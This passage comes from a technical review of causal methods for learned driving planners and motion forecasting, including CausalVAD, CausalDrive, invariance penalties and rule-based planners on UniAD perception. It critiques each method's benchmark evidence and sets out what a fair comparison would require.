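Tang and colleagues call their method an approximation and do not claim to have proved that it identifies causal effects. They answer the concern about losing useful information by noting that the gate can leave a vector unchanged. They also freeze the context vectors during training, because the network could otherwise disable the subtraction by shrinking them to zero. But training can also disable it by shrinking the gate, and the loss rewards only accurate outputs, whether or not they rely on a misleading cue.

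### CausalVAD's results

CausalVAD beat VAD-tiny on all three benchmarks, despite the weak derivation of its module. On nuScenes, its average distance from the human's path was 0.54 metres, compared with 0.74 for VAD-tiny, and its predicted collision rate was 0.11%, compared with 0.44%. The NAVSIM score rose from 80.5 to 87.2. In closed loop on Bench2Drive, the driving score rose from 42.7 to 49.8 and the success rate from 14.2% to 19.4%, or about 12 more routes out of 220. Tang and colleagues report that they trained the model only on nuScenes, so the other two benchmarks test it in new surroundings. Its Bench2Drive success rate is far below TFv6's 82%, although TFv6 was trained in CARLA.

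CausalVAD tests for data bias by comparing driving straight, which dominates nuScenes, with turning. It reduced the path error by 27% when driving straight (from 0.75 to 0.55 metres) and by 36% in turns (from 1.07 to 0.69). Collisions, however, fell by only about a third in turns, compared with 75% overall. The turns are rare but come from the same dataset, so this is a mild test of generalisation.

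A further test altered the speed reading:

| Speed reading | nuScenes error, VAD-tiny | nuScenes error, CausalVAD | Bench2Drive score, VAD-tiny | Bench2Drive score, CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.74 m | 0.54 m | 42.7 | 49.8 |
| Halved | 3.80 m | 2.84 m | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| Raised by half | 4.08 m | 3.26 m | 21.0 | 28.1 |
| Set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m | 12.1 | 18.1 |
| Set to 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m | 2.9 | 6.5 |

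Tang and colleagues conclude that CausalVAD depends less on the car's own speed. Its error did rise by fewer metres. In proportion, though, setting the speed to zero multiplied the error by about nine in both models, and halving it multiplied the error by about five in both. Only the absurd reading of 100 metres per second clearly separated them. In closed loop, CausalVAD led by 7 points with the correct speed and by 6 to 7 points with the speed halved, raised by half or set to zero. It was the better model throughout, but its advantage did not grow when the speed became unreliable, as it should if the model had stopped using speed as a shortcut. (The paper also states that its version of VAD-tiny has no ego-status input, which is hard to reconcile with these results.)

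CausalVAD's most favourable robustness result comes from adding noise to the model's internal map vectors. At the highest noise level, VAD-tiny's error rose from 0.74 to 2.35 metres, while CausalVAD's rose from 0.54 to 0.86. But noise damages useful map information as well as any misleading cue, so a planner that relied less on the map for any reason would also look robust.

The ablations, which remove or vary one part of the method at a time, show that each kind of module helps on its own. The collision rate fell to 0.26% with only the classification module and to 0.19% with only the other kind. Halving or doubling the number of clusters, or changing the clustering algorithm, made little difference. None of the tests replaced the context vectors with random ones, which would have removed the supposed causal content while keeping the network the same size. The modules add 4.7 million parameters,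 about 4%. Size alone does not obviously explain the improvement, since the larger standard VAD model had an error of 0.62 metres and a collision rate of 0.38%. But a few extra attention layers in the right place might help even if the vectors held no causal information.

The gains were smaller on SparseDrive, a stronger planner. The modules cut its error from 0.58 to 0.53 metres and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.06%, a difference of about one test sample. The results tables don't show how much results vary between training runs.

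### CausalDrive: the route and the response to traffic

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDrive*, build their causal assumption into what the planner learns to predict. A recorded path reflects both where the driver meant to go and how the driver reacted to traffic. A short drift to the left could be the start of a left turn or an impatient driver overtaking. Wei and colleagues assume that the route command, the map and the car's current state determine a *nominal* path, and that other road users affect only how the car departs from it. They describe the nominal path as an intervention:

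$$\tau^N \approx \tau \mid do(\text{no other road users})$$

The nominal path comes from a program, not from carrying out this intervention. The program chooses the lane that best fits the car's position and heading, follows the lane centre lines that agree with the command, and sets the speed from the current speed, the speed limit, traffic rules and the road's curvature. One part of the network learns to predict this path. Another part, a diffusion model, learns the difference between the nominal path and the human's path, a difference called driving style in the paper. A ranking network then picks one of several candidate plans.

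The baseline is DiffusionDrive, which generates complete paths without the split. The middle column scores the time left before a possible collision.

| Version | Time-to-collision score | NAVSIM v1 score |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 94.7 | 88.1 |
| Nominal path only | 70.7 | 78.7 |
| Nominal path and response to traffic | 95.7 | 89.9 |
| The same, with ranking | 95.9 | 91.2 |

The split accounts for 1.8 of the 3.1 points gained. The rest comes from the ranking network, which learns to predict the benchmark's score. DiffusionDriveV2, which adds reinforcement learning but no causal split, also reached 91.2. The closest non-causal counterpart is ResAD, which predicts corrections to a path that continues the car's current motion. It scored 88.8 with the same image network, so using a map-based nominal path instead may add about one point, although the two systems differ in other ways.

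CausalDrive's advantage on NAVSIM v2 was larger in difficult scenes. It scored 89.5 to DiffusionDriveV2's 87.5 overall, but 82.3 to 72.4 in scenes where the human driver departed furthest from the nominal path, as in dense traffic. It also outperformed both baselines when all three trained on the same random fraction of the data, although its lead over DiffusionDriveV2 shrank as the amount of data increased. Both results suggest that the split helps the network learn from rare examples.

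Whether the causal model explains the improvement is less clear. The map program supplies an additional training label for every scene, and extra labels often help for reasons unrelated to causal modelling, as predicting speed did in the 2019 NoCrash study. The split could reduce inertia, because the program's path would normally tell a stationary car to start moving on a clear road. But the network that predicts the difference also receives the car's state and the map, so it could learn to cancel the nominal path's acceleration when the car is stationary. "Style" also includes necessary responses, such as braking for a pedestrian, and any errors in the map program's output.

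Deleting the other road users from a scene would test the assumption directly, because the plan should then return to the nominal path. Wei and colleagues do not report such a test, or any closed-loop driving beyond NAVSIM's short simulations. A version of DrivoR that could not see the current traffic scored 91.1 on NAVSIM v1, so CausalDrive's 91.2 is weak evidence of how the model responds to other vehicles.

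Some papers also use "causal" to describe other changes to training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), for example, presents self-supervision guided by perception as a form of causal modelling.

### Causal methods in motion forecasting

Researchers who forecast the movements of pedestrians and vehicles have tested causal methods under clearer shifts, though a forecast does not steer a car. Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, assume three kinds of hidden variable: physical laws that hold everywhere, local styles of movement, and spurious features that do not cause the motion. They train on recordings from several places, called environments, and minimise

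$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Big[ R^e + \lambda \lVert \nabla_g R^e \rVert^2 \Big]$$

where $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$. The second term measures how strongly the final part of the network, $g$, would need to change to suit that environment alone. It is small when the same rule works everywhere, so it discourages the use of a cue whose meaning varies from place to place.

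To test this, they added an artificial cue to recordings of pedestrians. They gave each position a "noise" value that increased with how sharply the person was about to turn, multiplied by a factor that differed between environments. The factor ranged from 1 to 8 in training and went up to 64 in testing. *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* (Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test and added its own method, which applies backdoor adjustment to hidden variables that the network learns. The table gives each method's average error in metres.

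| Method | Factor 8 | Factor 16 | Factor 32 | Factor 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| Invariance penalty, λ = 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Learned backdoor adjustment | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

This pattern is expected of a method that has stopped using a misleading cue, because it should predict slightly worse while the cue is reliable and much better once the cue changes. CausalVAD instead did better everywhere by similar margins, as a generally stronger network would.

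The backdoor method's error does not change as the factor rises, so the planted reading has effectively no influence on the network's output. However, an engineer who suspected the reading could delete it and expect the same stability, without a causal graph. The advantage of these methods is that nobody has to know which input is misleading, as long as its meaning varies between the training environments.

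Results are weaker for differences in style. In simulations where people kept further apart than in training, the penalty alone left the error, averaged over five training runs, almost unchanged (0.191 metres, against 0.192). A network with a separate component for style reduced it to 0.112, and adding the penalty brought it to 0.107. Liu and colleagues expected the penalty to fail here because it discards everything that varies between places, including local habits that affect how people move. The style component also cut the error in the familiar environments by more than 40%, so its benefit was not specific to the change in style.

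Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues checked whether their network finds the same hidden variables each time it is trained. Across five runs, the variables meant to represent local style had a correlation of 0.96 after a simple rescaling and mixing. Those meant to represent universal laws had a correlation of only 0.05, so the network learned a different set of "universal" variables each time. The researchers say that past movements alone may not reveal such laws, and that learning to avoid obstacles, for example, would require images of the surroundings.

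In *CILF*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2023) apply a similar penalty to vehicle forecasting and add a learned filter meant to keep only causal features. They trained three forecasting models on recordings from three locations and tested them on a separate dataset from American roads. The method reduced the average error by 1–4% on the American dataset and by about 4–8% in the training locations, whereas a method designed for generalisation should help more on the new dataset.

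### Simpler remedies and a fair test

No published driving study appears to compare an explicit causal model with the main non-causal remedies on the same network, data and closed-loop benchmark. Tang and colleagues do not test dropout, but they argue that it is worse than their modules because it discards both useful and misleading speed information, while the modules remove only what matches a known context.

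*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports the nearest comparison, on the 27 Atari games with the planted digit. De Haan's network without its search stage did no better than plain cloning (73% of human performance). Three simple regularisers did better, averaged over eight training runs: ordinary dropout reached 79%, randomly shifting the image 88%, and dropping connected patches of the network's features 92%. Hiding whole objects at random outperformed all three. A second causality-based method, CRLR, scored −46%, worse than random play.

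This comparison favours simple regularisers, but it is partly unfair to the causal methods. De Haan and colleagues designed their network to try out policies and choose between them, and CRLR assumes that its inputs are already separate, meaningful variables, which pixels are not. The paper that makes this comparison also reports tests in CARLA, but these compare only non-causal regularisers.

A fair test in driving would need several things:

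- a control of equal size, such as CausalVAD with random context vectors, or CIM with two inputs chosen by correlation;
- simple competitors trained on the same data, including dropout of the suspected input, extra weight on frames where the action changes, and DAgger;
- a known cue that the experimenters can leave alone or change, to check that the causal method's advantage grows when the cue changes;
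- a change to a true cause, such as adding a pedestrian, because a policy that ignores everything would also be unaffected by a misleading cue;
- closed-loop driving, with several training runs for every method.

None of the causal methods above has passed all of these tests.

| Method | Control without the causal part | Is the advantage larger under shift? | Closed loop | Several training runs |
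|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIM | Yes, all 128 numbers | Possibly, but within chance | Yes | Not reported |
| CausalVAD | Yes, but not of equal size | Mixed | Yes, Bench2Drive | Not reported |
| CausalDrive | Only approximate | Larger in hard scenes, no new surroundings | No | Not reported |
| Invariance penalty | Yes, same network | Yes for a planted cue, no for style | No, forecasting only | Yes, five |

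### Planners with causes written by hand

A rule-based planner is the most explicit causal model, because a programmer decides what may affect the car. If the program slows down only for obstacles, traffic and the shape of the road, a roadside letterbox cannot make the car brake unless the perception system mistakes it for an obstacle. Earlier comparisons with learned policies were hard to interpret because the modular systems in the NoCrash study seemed to perceive the road badly, while the planners on nuPlan received perfect information.

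Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, removes this difficulty by giving both kinds of planner the same imperfect perception. Look freezes the perception part of UniAD and replaces only its learned planner. The 16 replacements are textbook planners that each combine one of four methods for finding a path with one of four methods for choosing how to drive along it. They receive UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, but no detailed map.

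On HUGSIM's 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0, and nine of the 16 textbook planners did better. The best scored 41.8, a gain of 9.7 points with a standard error of 1.4. This planner searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimises the steering and speed while checking where each moving vehicle will be. Look had tuned it on nuScenes and did not adjust it for HUGSIM.

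The gain was 19 points when the simulator placed a stationary car in the scene and 18 points with an oncoming car. There was no gain against cars that steered towards the planner's own car, because UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn. The gain was largest (15 points) where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, so caution does not explain the overall result. The textbook planner completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car. In those 31 runs, the perception was good enough to avoid the crash, so UniAD's planner was at fault.

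This is better evidence for hand-written structure than any learned causal method provides, but it does not isolate the benefit of knowing the causes. The textbook planner also searches through possible paths and checks each one for collisions while driving, which UniAD's network does only to a limited extent. UniAD is also an old model, and the learned model WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, though with its own perception. On nuPlan's standard test with replayed traffic, the best textbook planner scored 90.0 and the purely learned Diffusion Planner scored 89.9. A version of Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement scored 94.3.

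A planner whose causes are written by hand can still fail in ways that resemble causal confusion. UniAD supplies no speed limit, so Look derives the target speed from the car's current speed and sets a minimum. Without a minimum, such a rule could keep a slow car slow, much as inertia does in a cloned policy. One family of the textbook planners, which fixes the path and searches only for a speed profile, barely accelerated from its starting speed of 1 metre per second and covered little of the route.
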